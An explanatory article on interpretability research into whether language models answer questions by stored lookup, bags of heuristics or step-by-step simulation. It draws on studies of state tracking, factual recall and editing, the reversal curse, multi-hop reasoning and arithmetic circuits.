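# Lookup or simulation: how language models answer questions about the world, and what written reasoning and tools add

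## What it means to look up an answer and what it means to simulate

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, trained on a very large body of writing to predict what comes next from the words so far. People ask it about arithmetic, chess positions, medical cases or the plots of stories. Many of these questions are about a situation that changes, for example, where an object ends up after several people have moved it, or what value a variable holds after a program has run. We can't tell from a correct answer alone how the model arrived at it. The training text may have contained the answer. The model may have combined many rough regularities that happened to favor the same answer. Or it may have represented the situation and worked out the result one change at a time.

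Researchers disagree about how much language models look up answers and how much they simulate, and part of the disagreement is over words. The usual term is "world model", and Melanie Mitchell's *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* quotes several differing definitions of it. The survey *World Models* (2026) requires a world model to predict how an environment changes and how the changes depend on what an agent does. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) requires only that the network represent the present state of the world. The loosest use of the term covers whatever inside a system lets it answer questions about a situation. This is the safest definition to start from because it leaves open whether the system uses a store of answers, a set of rules of thumb or a simulation.

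### Five balls and ten swaps

Five balls, labelled A to E, lie in a row in places 1 to 5. A swap exchanges the balls in two of the places. Someone makes four swaps and asks for the final order.

| Swap | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| (start) | ABCDE |
| places 1 and 3 | CBADE |
| places 2 and 3 | CABDE |
| places 1 and 5 | EABDC |
| places 3 and 4 | EADBC |

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) used a puzzle of this kind, reordering five objects. They chose it because Barrington proved in 1986 that many other tasks can be converted into reorderings of five or more objects. These tasks include running any machine with a finite number of states and evaluating expressions built from "and", "or" and "not". Swapping is also a demanding kind of change. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts changes by what they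 do to variables in a program. From easiest to hardest, a change can set a variable permanently, overwrite it with a new value, compute its new value from the old one (x becomes x + 5), or let variables take their values from each other, as a swap does.

A **lookup** retrieves the response stored for a cue without working out any intermediate states. Here the cue is the whole list of swaps and the response is EADBC. Five places allow ten different swaps, so there are 10 × 10 = 100 lists of two swaps and 10^10 lists of ten. A full table for lists of ten swaps therefore needs ten billion rows for the starting order ABCDE alone.

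A **heuristic** links a partial feature of the question to a range of likely answers, and is right often but not always. One heuristic for the balls is to find the last swap that mentions a place and answer with the ball that *started* in the other place of that swap. If there is only one swap, this rule is always right about the two places involved. For the four swaps above, it correctly gives E for place 1 and D for place 3, but it is wrong about the other three places because the other ball had already moved before that place's last swap. Its answers for the five places are ECDCA, which includes C twice and omits B. A **bag of heuristics** combines many such rules by adding up their votes, without following an ordered procedure. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes the rules in such a bag as disconnected rules of thumb, some of which may contradict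 each other. Another rule in the bag might use only the number of swaps. Every swap turns an even reordering into an odd one or the reverse, so the count alone excludes 60 of the 120 possible orders.

A **simulation** holds a state and applies a transition rule to it repeatedly, so that each result is the input to the next step:

s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t))

The state s(t) is everything about the situation at time t that is needed to work out what happens next, a(t) is the event that occurs, and f is the transition rule. For the balls, s(0) is ABCDE, a(0) is "swap 1 and 3", and s(1) is CBADE. The current order is enough for the state, because the result of the next swap doesn't depend on how the balls got there. If the list could also contain the instruction "undo the last swap", the state would have to include the last swap too. When chance is involved, the rule gives probabilities for the possible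 next states. *World Reasoning Arena* (2026) defines a world model this way, as a function that takes a state and an action, yields a next state drawn from p(s′ | s, a), and runs repeatedly to produce a trajectory.

The formula simulates the balls only if its internal steps also correspond to steps in the world. Suppose r translates an internal state into the order it stands for, and F is what a real swap does to the balls. Then r(f(s, a)) must equal F(r(s), a). That is, taking the internal step and then reading off the order must give the same result as reading off the order and then moving the balls.

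With 120 possible orders and ten possible swaps, the complete transition rule fits in a table of 120 × 10 = 1,200 entries. The same table works for a list of ten swaps or ten thousand. A simulation may therefore use a lookup for each step, but it doesn't contain a stored answer for the whole list. It can also replace the table with the instruction "exchange the contents of the two places". This instruction works for any number of balls without getting longer, whereas a table for ten balls would need 3,628,800 orders × 45 swaps, or about 163 million entries.

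Mitchell reports that the MIT researcher Jacob Andreas proposed a finer scale, using the solar system as an example. The lowest level is a table of memorised answers. The next is a map, which shows which planet is nearest the Sun but not where Mercury will be tomorrow. An orrery, a clockwork model of the planets, gives tomorrow's positions but cannot show what would happen if the Sun were five per cent heavier. That requires the highest level, a simulator that includes gravity. For the balls, a record of the current order is a map, and a record that changes correctly with every swap is at least an orrery. The highest level hardly applies to such a simple toy because swapping is its only law.

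### Why correct answers do not settle it

A large enough lookup table gives the same order as a simulation for every list of ten swaps. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg give the example of tic-tac-toe, where a programmer could write a table of move sequences that predicts every next board perfectly, but it would be odd to say that this program has a model of the game. Telling lookup from simulation therefore requires evidence other than the answers to familiar questions.

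Lookup and simulation differ on new questions. A table that stops at ten swaps has no entry for a list of eleven, but a simulator can apply the transition rule once more. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) makes the same distinction between a table, which maps inputs already seen to stored outputs, and a function, which also handles new inputs. Questions can also be new in ways other than length. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) says a simulator should stay coherent over long stretches, be sensitive to interventions, and respect the constraints of its world. With the balls, an intervention could replace ball A with a ball F after the second swap, which would make the final order EFDBC. The constraint is that each ball is in exactly one place, and ECDCA breaks it because C appears twice.

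A related test uses different lists of swaps that have the same effect. Swapping places 1 and 2 twice leaves ABCDE unchanged, so the outcome of any later swaps should be the same as if those two had not happened. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this kind of reasoning to build measures for worlds that are deterministic finite automata, which are machines with finitely many states in which each event leads from a given state to exactly one next state. The row of balls is such an automaton, with 120 states.

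Intermediate states are more direct evidence. A simulation of the four swaps has to pass through CBADE, CABDE and EABDC, or through internal states that stand for them, but a lookup doesn't have to. If someone changed the second order from CABDE to ACBDE, a simulation would apply the remaining swaps to the new order and end with ECDBA. This test requires access to the system's internal states.

Lookup and simulation also scale differently. Each added swap makes the full table ten times longer, but reading one entry takes the same effort. The simulation needs almost no storage, but each swap adds a step, and the steps have to happen in order. So a simulator should slow down or accumulate errors as the list of swaps grows, while a lookup should depend on whether that list was stored.

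None of these signs is conclusive on its own. A table could in principle hold the answers to any finite set of test questions, and people who simulate also remember results they have seen before. A system may also mix lookup and simulation. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think it's possible that many networks combine a world model with assorted heuristics.

### How a transformer produces a word

Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A program cuts the text into **tokens**, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of **layers**. The vector at each position in the text, as it moves through the layers, is called the **residual stream**. Each layer uses it to compute a result, which it adds back to the stream so that later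 layers can still use what earlier ones added.

Each layer has two parts. **Attention** moves information between positions. In the formula that *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* gives, position i receives

Σ_{j≤i} softmax_j(q_i · k_j) v_j

Every position computes a query q, a key k and a value v from its own vector. The product of the query at i and the key at j measures how well they match. The softmax function turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and position i receives the weighted average of the values. The condition j ≤ i limits each position to itself and earlier text. The **feed-forward** part then applies a small network to each position separately. In the ball example, attention could bring "swap 1 and 3" to the position that holds "swap 2 and 3", and the feed-forward part could work out their combined effect.

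One run of the input through all layers is a **forward pass**. It produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. Each pass goes through the same fixed number of layers whether the list contains two swaps or two hundred, which limits how many dependent steps the model can perform in one pass. Within a pass, a layer's results can reach only the layers above it. But if the model writes CBADE after the first swap, those letters enter at the first layer on the next pass, just as if the user had typed them, and all the layers are available for the second swap.

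### Reading the activations, and changing them

The numbers inside the network during a pass are its activations. Researchers can record all of them, but they come without labels. A **probe** is a small classifier trained to read a given quantity from the activations. To look for the order of the balls, a researcher could run the model on several thousand lists of swaps, save the vector at the last position after, say, the tenth layer, and train a linear classifier to predict which ball is in place 1. This training doesn't change the model. The researcher then tests the classifier on lists that weren't used to train it. Random guessing is right one time in five, so a score well above that means the tenth layer carries information about place 1.

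What else simulation means is less clear, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg set out the difficulties. They write W for the world, here the row of balls. An observation turns W into input text, the lower layers turn the text into activations Z, and the upper layers turn Z into an output. The activations contain a world model if a simple function g reads from Z the same simplified picture of the world that one would get by looking at W directly. The function must be simple because a probe that is itself a powerful network might take the raw list of swaps from the activations and work out the order by itself, in which case its success would reveal little about the model.

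They add two conditions. The model has *learned* the picture only if an equally simple function could not have computed it directly from the input. This condition fails more often than one might think, because counts of which words occur near each other already contain a rough map of geography. The picture is *emergent* only if it is not already in the output. For example, a network that prints the full order of the balls has to represent that order at some point, but a network that only answers "which ball is in place 3?" does not have to.

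A probe can meet all these conditions without showing how the model gets its answer. For example, a model's activations might have two halves, one holding the order of the balls and the other a bag of heuristics, with the upper layers taking input only from the heuristics. The probe would find the order with perfect accuracy, but erasing the order would not change any of the model's answers. Activations contain thousands of numbers, so a linear probe will often find something that correlates with the quantity in question, whether or not the network uses it.

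To test whether a network uses the information it holds, researchers change that information and observe the effect on the output. A well-known early example is the sentiment neuron, which Li, Viégas and Wattenberg also describe. In 2017, Radford and colleagues studied a network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews and found a single unit whose activity tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When they held the unit at one value, the network wrote negative reviews, and when they held it at another, it wrote positive ones. The unit therefore affected the text, although it did not determine which character came next.

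**Activation patching** is a more general version: the researcher replaces some internal activations with those from another input and sees whether the output changes accordingly. Li, Guo and Andreas do this with pairs of lists that differ in the first reordering. For the balls, the clean list would be the four swaps above, ending in EADBC. The corrupted list might begin with "swap 1 and 2" instead of "swap 1 and 3" and end in ECDAB. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted list, overwrites the activations at chosen positions and a chosen layer with those saved from the clean run, and lets the pass continue. Let LD be the log-probability of the clean answer minus that of the corrupted answer. The effect of the patch is then

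(LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

A score of 0 means the patch made no difference, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer. If LD is 6 on the clean run, −4 on the corrupted run and 1 after the patch, the score is 5/10, or 0.5.

A high score shows that the overwritten activations matter to the answer but does not by itself show what they encode, which is one reason to use probes and patches together. A low score can also mislead, because several layers may read from and write to the same residual stream. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg point out that an effective change to a world model may therefore have to be made at several layers at once.

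### Craik's small-scale model

In *The Nature of Explanation*, the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943) suggested that thinking might involve running a model of the world. He divided prediction into three stages: translating an external process into symbols, reasoning from these to other symbols, and translating those back into external events. He argued that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head can try out alternatives and react to situations before they arise.

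Craik's favourite example was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that traces the height of the tide by adding up oscillations of different frequencies. It looks nothing like the sea, but Craik counts it as a model because it has a similar "relation-structure", meaning that it works in the same way as the process it parallels, in the respects that matter at the time. Johnson-Laird and Ragni (2024), in *Reasoning about possibilities*, summarise him as holding that mental models have the same relations between input and output as the things they simulate. That condition is weaker than the one in Craik's text. The two tables for the balls differ in the same way, since a complete lookup table has all the right inputs and outputs but works quite differently. Craik also remarked that people can do long calculations on paper that they could not do in their heads.

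The psychological theory of mental models, which Johnson-Laird began more than 25 years later, requires a closer likeness, in which a model's structure corresponds as far as possible to that of the situation. *Differences between Spatial and Visual Mental Representations* gives an example in which a person told that A is left of B and that B is right of C builds a particular row, such as A C B. The row C A B also fits both statements, so they don't determine whether A is left or right of C. Johnson-Laird and Ragni report that people reason faster and more accurately when the premises allow only one model than when they allow several. This difference in speed and accuracy is evidence that people build models, and one would look for the same kind of evidence in a machine.

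### Simulating the balls and simulating a writer

On the Alignment Forum, a website for research on the safety of advanced AI, "simulate" usually has another meaning, which comes from the essay *Simulators* (2022) by the pseudonymous writer Janus. Janus proposed that a model trained to predict text is best thought of as a simulator, and the characters and processes that appear in its text as *simulacra*. The essay compares the network to the laws of physics, which govern both a person sitting an exam and a falling rock but are neither of them. The state is the text so far, and the network supplies the transition rule by giving probabilities for the next token. Sampling a token and appending it to the text produces the next state.

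In this sense every language model that writes is a simulator, however it works inside, and a giant table of text frequencies would be one too. The model simulates whatever would have produced the text, very often a human author. It can do this without simulating the situation the author is writing about. Suppose the text so far reads like the exam paper of a careless pupil who has just been asked about the five balls. A good continuation may well contain the wrong order, because it simulates the pupil rather than the balls. Conversely, a small network trained only on lists of swaps could track the balls exactly with no author to imitate.

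In a comment on the essay, Rohin Shah defended its central claim as a good first approximation for predicting what a model will write. The method is to work out which real process most likely produced the text so far, and then what that process would produce next. He added that some readers had gone too far in expecting the model's internal mechanisms to involve simulations. Oliver Habryka, another commenter, doubted that the approximation describes what happens inside the network at all, since it more or less restates the task the network was trained on.

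Another suggestion from these forums, this one about the model's internals, is that a language model resembles a fuzzy key-value table. An ordinary key-value table returns a stored value when the key matches exactly, while a fuzzy one compares the input with a vast number of stored patterns, most of them shallow, and every pattern that matches well enough adds its own prediction to the residual stream. The contributor who made the suggestion called it a tentative guess and argued for it on the grounds that deep networks seem to behave like large collections of fairly short paths. In the terms above, such a table is a cross between a lookup and a bag of heuristics. A model that worked this way could still simulate over many passes. Its table could hold the 1,200 transitions of the five balls, and the model could step through the swaps one at a time by writing down each new order and consulting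 the table again.

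## Answering from stored associations

Given the words "Beats Music is owned by", a language model can continue with "Apple". The prompt doesn't contain the answer, so the model has to get it from its parameters, the numbers set during training. The model also has no changes to keep track of, so questions like this are the closest it comes to a pure lookup.

### A feed-forward layer as a soft table

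The idea of a fuzzy key-value table fits one part of the transformer especially well. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that the feed-forward layers of a transformer, which hold about two-thirds of its parameters, have almost the form of such a table:

FF(x) = Σ_i f(x · k_i) v_i

Here x is the vector that arrives at one position in the text. Each neuron i in the layer has a key k_i and a value v_i. The product x · k_i measures how well the input matches the key. The function f, which typically turns negative numbers into zero, converts this product into the neuron's activation. The layer multiplies each neuron's value by its activation and adds the results. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the same formula with constant bias terms added, and says the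 number of neurons is usually four times the length of x.

Suppose a layer has three neurons, with keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). If x is (1, 0), the activations are 1, 0 and 0, and the output is v_1, as it would be with an ordinary table. If x is (0.9, 0.2), the activations are 0.9, 0.2 and 0, and the output is 0.9 v_1 + 0.2 v_2. The lookup is soft in that a partial match returns part of a value. A feed-forward layer can hold facts because its keys and values are parameters, which stay the same for every text, whereas attention computes its keys and values anew from each text.

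Geva and colleagues studied what the entries contain in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 neurons per layer. They sampled ten keys from each layer, collected the 25 training passages that most activated each key, and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. One key in layer 1 responded to text ending in the word "substitutes", and one in layer 16 responded to passages about television shows. Up to layer 9, most of the patterns were shallow, such as a shared last word, while later layers responded more to topics and meanings.

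The values were harder to interpret. The researchers converted each one into probabilities for the next word and compared the most probable word, its top word, with the word that followed the key's strongest example. In the upper layers the two matched in up to 3.5 per cent of cases. This is far above the 0.0004 per cent expected by chance, but it still means that few entries take the simple form "after this phrase, write that word". A typical passage activated between 10 and 50 per cent of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68 per cent of passages the layer's top word was not the top word of any single neuron. So the layer has the formula of a table, but its output is usually a blend of hundreds of entries.

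### From the subject to the answer

Language models use more than one layer to answer a factual question. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced about 1,200 correctly answered questions through each of two models, GPT-2 with 48 layers and GPT-J with 28, and found that the process had three steps.

The first takes place at the last word of the subject, here "Music". Early feed-forward layers add information about the subject to the vector at that position. When the researchers translated such vectors into words, the results for "Iron Man" included Marvel, Ultron, armor and Stark. In the later layers, nearly half of the top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off ten consecutive feed-forward layers early in GPT-2 reduced that share by about 88 per cent, whereas switching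 off attention reduced it by less than 30 per cent. In a prompt like the Beats Music one, "is owned by" comes after the subject and attention only reaches backwards, so the added information can't depend on what the question asks. The network narrows down this broad set of associations later.

In the second step, attention carries the relation, "is owned by", to the last position, where the model produces its answer. In the third step, attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) in the upper layers extract the matching attribute from the subject's vector. To check this order, the researchers blocked the last position from attending to chosen words over several neighbouring layers. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent, while blocking the other words in earlier layers lowered it by 35 to 45 per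 cent.

The third step selects the answer from many candidates. Just before it, the correct answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the words readable from the subject's vector. In 68.2 per cent of the questions, at least one attention layer then added a contribution with the correct answer as its top word, compared with 31.3 per cent for feed-forward layers. Some attention heads held the pairing of subject and answer in their own parameters, so the feed-forward layers are not the only place where such associations are stored.

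### Rewriting a single fact

If a language model stores a fact like an entry in a table, it should be possible to overwrite that fact. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where to make such an edit. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added random noise to the vectors for the subject, so that the model often failed to give the answer, Seattle. Then they restored the original internal vectors one at a time, a form of activation patching. Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring only the layer 15 vector at the subject's last word recovered 8.7 of those points. At that position, the contribution of the feed-forward layers peaked at 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

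They then changed the weights. Let k be the pattern of activations that "Space Needle" produces across the neurons of one middle layer, let W be the matrix that turns such patterns into the layer's output, and let v be an output that makes the model write "Paris". The new matrix is

W′ = W + (v − Wk) uᵀ / (uᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives v, so the edited layer now returns Paris for the Space Needle. For any other pattern, the output changes in proportion to the pattern's dot product with u, which is k adjusted for how often the neurons fire together in ordinary text. Subjects with unrelated patterns therefore keep their old outputs.

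Meng and colleagues tried 7,500 such false facts, one at a time. After the edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the original practically every time, and for 96.4 per cent of paraphrased prompts. For similar subjects that should not have changed, it rated the correct answer as more probable 75.4 per cent of the time, against 78.1 per cent before any edit. Ordinary retraining of one layer on the false fact also installed it, but the figure for similar subjects fell to 40.4 per cent. The edits also affected longer passages. After one that made Pierre Curie's field medicine, the model generated text about him working with the physician Joseph Lister.

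This is weaker evidence than it seems that facts are stored in the middle feed-forward layers. Hase and colleagues changed facts by editing weights in places other than those where tracing had located them, as Geva and colleagues note in their 2023 study. A successful edit shows that a layer can hold a fact, but not that the fact was there before. The location also differs between families of models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early feed-forward layers in GPT-style models but finds factual associations concentrated more in attention in models based on Alibaba's Qwen. The general picture of a stored association that the subject triggers has held up better.

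### Associations that run one way

Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" did not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle," so Meng and colleagues needed a second edit for the second sentence. This suggests that the model stores the two associations separately.

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that ordinary training has the same one-way effect. They invented facts about fictional people, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained the finished model a little further) on 30 paraphrases of each, all with the name and description in the same order. Given a description, the largest model supplied the name 96.7 per cent of the time if the training sentences had put the description first, but 0 per cent of the time if they had put the name first. In the name-first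 case, the correct name was no more probable than a random one. More data, other model sizes and extra examples of *other* facts in both orders made no difference.

In the key-value picture, this failure occurs because the sentence about Daphne Barrington trains the network to produce the description after the name, but not the name after the description. The name becomes the key and the description the value. A phone book sorted by name has the same problem if you want to know whose number you have, although a reader could go through the whole book, and a forward pass can't search the parameters that way. GPT-4 easily reverses the sentence when it is in the prompt, so the model can make the inference even though training on the sentence doesn't store the result.

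The effect is milder for real facts. When asked for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, GPT-4 gave a correct parent 79 per cent of the time. When asked for the child of each parent it had named, it was correct 33 per cent of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name her son. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what GPT-4's training text contained. Berglund and colleagues suspect that the text more often names the celebrity first.

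Later work mostly supports an explanation based on word order. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which exposure to both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly equal, and rules out a failure to understand inverse relations. The training objective matters too. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model trained with a different objective from Llama's, reached about 80 per cent on a reversal task where Llama scored zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues report that more text alone doesn't solve the problem, which they found even after training on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to Zipf's law, under which a few things are mentioned very often and most things rarely, so many facts have too few mentions to appear in both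 orders. They propose training on each text both forwards and backwards while keeping names intact.

Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, looked inside models whose training objectives let them pass the reversal test and found little sign of a single, two-way record of each fact. Their probes suggest that the two directions are separate entries, and that a reverse entry forms only if training makes the model predict the original subject. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) gives more reason to hope for a unified record. It attributes the failure to how transformers tie concepts together and presents a changed architecture that learns to reverse facts.

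A fair test also needs a relation with a true inverse, because "B is A" does not always follow from "A is B". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the task by pairs of relations, such as parent and child, instead of by swapping words. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) still lists reverse questions and rare facts among the things recent models are likely to get wrong, though it adds that extra computation at the time of answering may help. The 33 per cent figure is for GPT-4 in 2023 and shouldn't be taken as the rate for current models.

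### Two lookups in a row

"The capital of the state containing Dallas is" needs two facts. Dallas leads to Texas, and Texas leads to Austin:

capital(state(Dallas)) = Austin

Researchers call each lookup a hop, and Texas, which isn't in the question, the **bridge entity**. Two swaps of the five balls have the same structure, because the order after the first swap, CBADE, is the input to the second, just as Texas is the input to the second lookup. A network could have every single-step entry it needs and still fail if it can't use one result as the next cue within the same forward pass. Models do get two-hop questions wrong even when they answer both single questions correctly. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) recounts that Press and colleagues called this the compositionality gap in 2023.

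Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, tested the two hops separately on 45,595 prompts, using three sizes of Meta's LLaMA-2 model. One prompt was "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge is Stevie Wonder. To test the first hop, they changed the song from "Thriller" to "Superstition" and checked whether "Stevie" became more probable in the vector at the end of the song title. The probability rose in up to 71 per cent of cases in the smallest model, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance, and more often in larger models.

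For the second hop, they strengthened the internal trace of Stevie Wonder and checked whether the model's answer moved closer to the one it gave for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". It did in about 60 per cent of cases, and this share hardly rose with model size. The effects for both hops occurred together about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent expected by chance. Results varied widely by question type. For up to 23 per cent of types, the evidence for both hops appeared in more than 80 per cent of prompts.

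### Why the second lookup can come too late

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, looked for the layers where each hop happens in questions like "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". They copied a vector from the question into a second prompt, where it replaced the last name in a list of names with short descriptions. If the model then described John Lennon, the bridge in this example, the vector stood for him. In six models, the bridge could be read at the end of the first hop in 41 to 78 per cent of cases. On questions that the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, the bridge first appeared around layer 8 on average, and the final answer appeared at the last position around layer 17.

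This order can prevent a model from combining two facts it has stored. Suppose the model resolves "the state containing Dallas" to Texas in layer 12, but its entry for the capital of Texas is in layer 9. If someone asks for the capital of Texas directly, the word "Texas" passes through layer 9 and the model can retrieve the answer. In the two-hop question, the model doesn't identify Texas until layer 12, and a forward pass doesn't return to earlier layers. To answer such questions reliably, the model would need the second fact in the later layers as well.

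Biran and colleagues tested this on questions where a model answered each hop correctly alone but failed on the two together. They took a vector from a later layer, inserted it at the same position in an earlier layer and continued the pass from there, in effect running those layers twice. In up to 66 per cent of the failures, some choice of layers produced the right answer. That figure is a ceiling, since it counts a question as solved if any pair of layers works. The result shows that the information was present, but the method doesn't give the model a way to choose the layers itself.

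Delay does not fully explain these failures. In four of the six models, the bridge appeared later on average in failed questions than in successful ones, but in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B it appeared slightly earlier. According to the survey *Opening the Black Box* by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), Yu and colleagues found in 2025 that the bridge can also become so prominent in the upper layers that it outranks the correct answer. The model would then answer the Dallas question with "Texas". Researchers have also begun to doubt that hops line up with layers this neatly. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) tests that assumption and looks for other mechanisms that could explain the same behaviour.

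### Straight from Dallas to Austin

A model may answer a two-hop question correctly using only one hop. Dallas and Austin appear together in many texts, so a model could simply have learned that "capital" and "Dallas" go with "Austin". In the ball-swapping example, the equivalent would be a full lookup table for lists of two swaps.

Biran and colleagues tested for such shortcuts by removing part of each question and checking whether the model gave the same answer. If a model still answers "Yoko Ono" after "The spouse of Imagine is", it didn't need to identify the performer. This test excluded roughly 10 to 14 per cent of their questions, depending on the model. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, went further and dropped every question whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training.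 One example is the question of which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. Johansson and the United States appear together in so many sentences that a correct answer is little evidence that the model worked out the year. Pan and colleagues report that accuracy falls by a factor of nearly three when questions with such shortcuts are removed, and that when a shortcut is available, the bridge entity tends not to be detectable inside the model.

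Editing a model's stored facts is another way to check whether it goes through Texas. If an edit changed the capital of Texas to Houston, a model that does so should answer "Houston" to the Dallas question, while one with a direct association would still answer "Austin". Such edits often fail to spread to the facts that depend on them, as Yang and colleagues note (2024). The finding by Biran and colleagues may partly explain this, since an edit in an early layer would also come too early for the second hop to use.

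### Facts that have never met

The cleanest way to exclude shortcuts is to invent the facts. Balesni and colleagues did this in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024). They fine-tuned models on sets of three made-up entities linked by two facts. For some sets, the training data also included the combined two-hop question and its answer, to encourage the model to learn the general skill. For the rest, it included only the two separate facts, and the combined question was saved for the test. Every model answered questions about single facts well. On the combined test questions, every model did well when it could write out the middle step, but accuracy was at chance when it could not.

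This failure may have more to do with how fine-tuning stores new facts than with an inability to do two lookups in one pass. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) argues that the failure occurs because fine-tuning teaches a model to give a name as its answer, while the second lookup requires that name in the form the network uses for a subject it is about to look up. When the experimenters stored new facts in that form, the model combined them more often than it combined facts it had already learned.

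Practice on questions that combine facts also matters. Pan and colleagues describe experiments in which small transformers, trained from scratch, first memorised the combinations they had seen and only much later began to combine facts in general. This change came sooner when the training data contained more worked-out combinations for each basic fact, and ordinary text often contains too few of them.

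Recent large models do much better than chance at combining facts they learned in their original training. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built a set of questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" and required an immediate answer. Tesla died at 86, and element 86 is radon. Hardly any text can have linked Tesla to radon, so a correct answer is unlikely to come from a direct association. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 60 per cent of the two-hop questions and 34 per cent of the three-hop questions right. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 got 31 and 7 per cent, which was still better than its successor, Opus 4.5.

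## Combining many rules of thumb

There are too many arithmetic questions for a model to store every answer, and a model that has to answer immediately can't write out the working. Arithmetic is therefore a good place to look for a bag of heuristics. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) analyzed how four models do arithmetic. The models were the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama 3, and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They concluded that the models add up the effects of many partial rules, rather than remembering the answers or following a school method. Their most detailed results are for the smaller Llama 3.

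### Subtracting 68 from 226

The paper's running example is "226 − 68 =". Llama 3 treats each whole number below 1,000 as a single token, so it has to produce the full answer, 158, in one forward pass.

The researchers first used activation patching to find the parts of the network that matter. They replaced one component's activations at a time with those from an unrelated question, such as "21 + 17 =", and measured how much the probability of 158 fell and the probability of 38 rose. Only a few attention heads had much effect. One copies the first number to the last position, another copies the operator, and a third copies the second number. The feed-forward layers in the upper half of the network then work out the answer. A probe could read the answer reliably only at the last position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards.

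To check that they had found the right parts, which they call a circuit, they kept these and replaced the output of every other component with its average over all arithmetic questions. Let NL be the score the model gives the correct answer, divided by its highest score for any token. The circuit's faithfulness is then

(NL circuit − NL all averaged) / (NL full model − NL all averaged)

The circuit's average faithfulness across addition, subtraction, multiplication and division was 0.96, where 1 means that it does as well as the full model. A smaller circuit, with only about 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of the later feed-forward layers, still had high faithfulness. These tests used only questions that the model answers correctly, so the results apply only to its correct answers.

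Since each neuron acts like one entry in a soft table, the researchers could check which pairs of numbers activate it and which answers it makes more probable. One neuron in layer 24 responds strongly to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. If both numbers are between 0 and 300, this covers 4,216 subtractions, so the neuron isn't a stored answer to 226 − 68. It also doesn't need to subtract exactly, because the rough sizes of the two numbers are enough to place the result in the range.

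Other neurons respond to a digit pattern, to a remainder after division by a small number, or to two equal numbers. In subtraction, a neuron that responds to equal numbers favors 0. Some neurons respond to only one of the two numbers, for example when the first is even. These often pass information to later layers instead of favoring particular answers. The table shows how three rules could single out 158, with each rule weighted equally for simplicity. The first rule is the real neuron from layer 24, and the other two are of kinds that Nikankin and colleagues describe.

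| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Remainder 2 after division by 3 | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| 168 | yes | yes | no | 2 |
| 155 | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| 98 | no | yes | yes | 2 |
| 148 | no | yes | no | 1 |

No single rule gives the answer, but 158 is the only number that satisfies all three. In the real model, many more neurons contribute, with different strengths, and each slightly raises the score of the right answer.

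An automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such rule. A neuron counted as a match if the questions it most affected overlapped by at least 60 per cent with those the rule covers. The labels are approximate, because this standard is fairly loose and the researchers wrote the list of rules after looking at the neurons.

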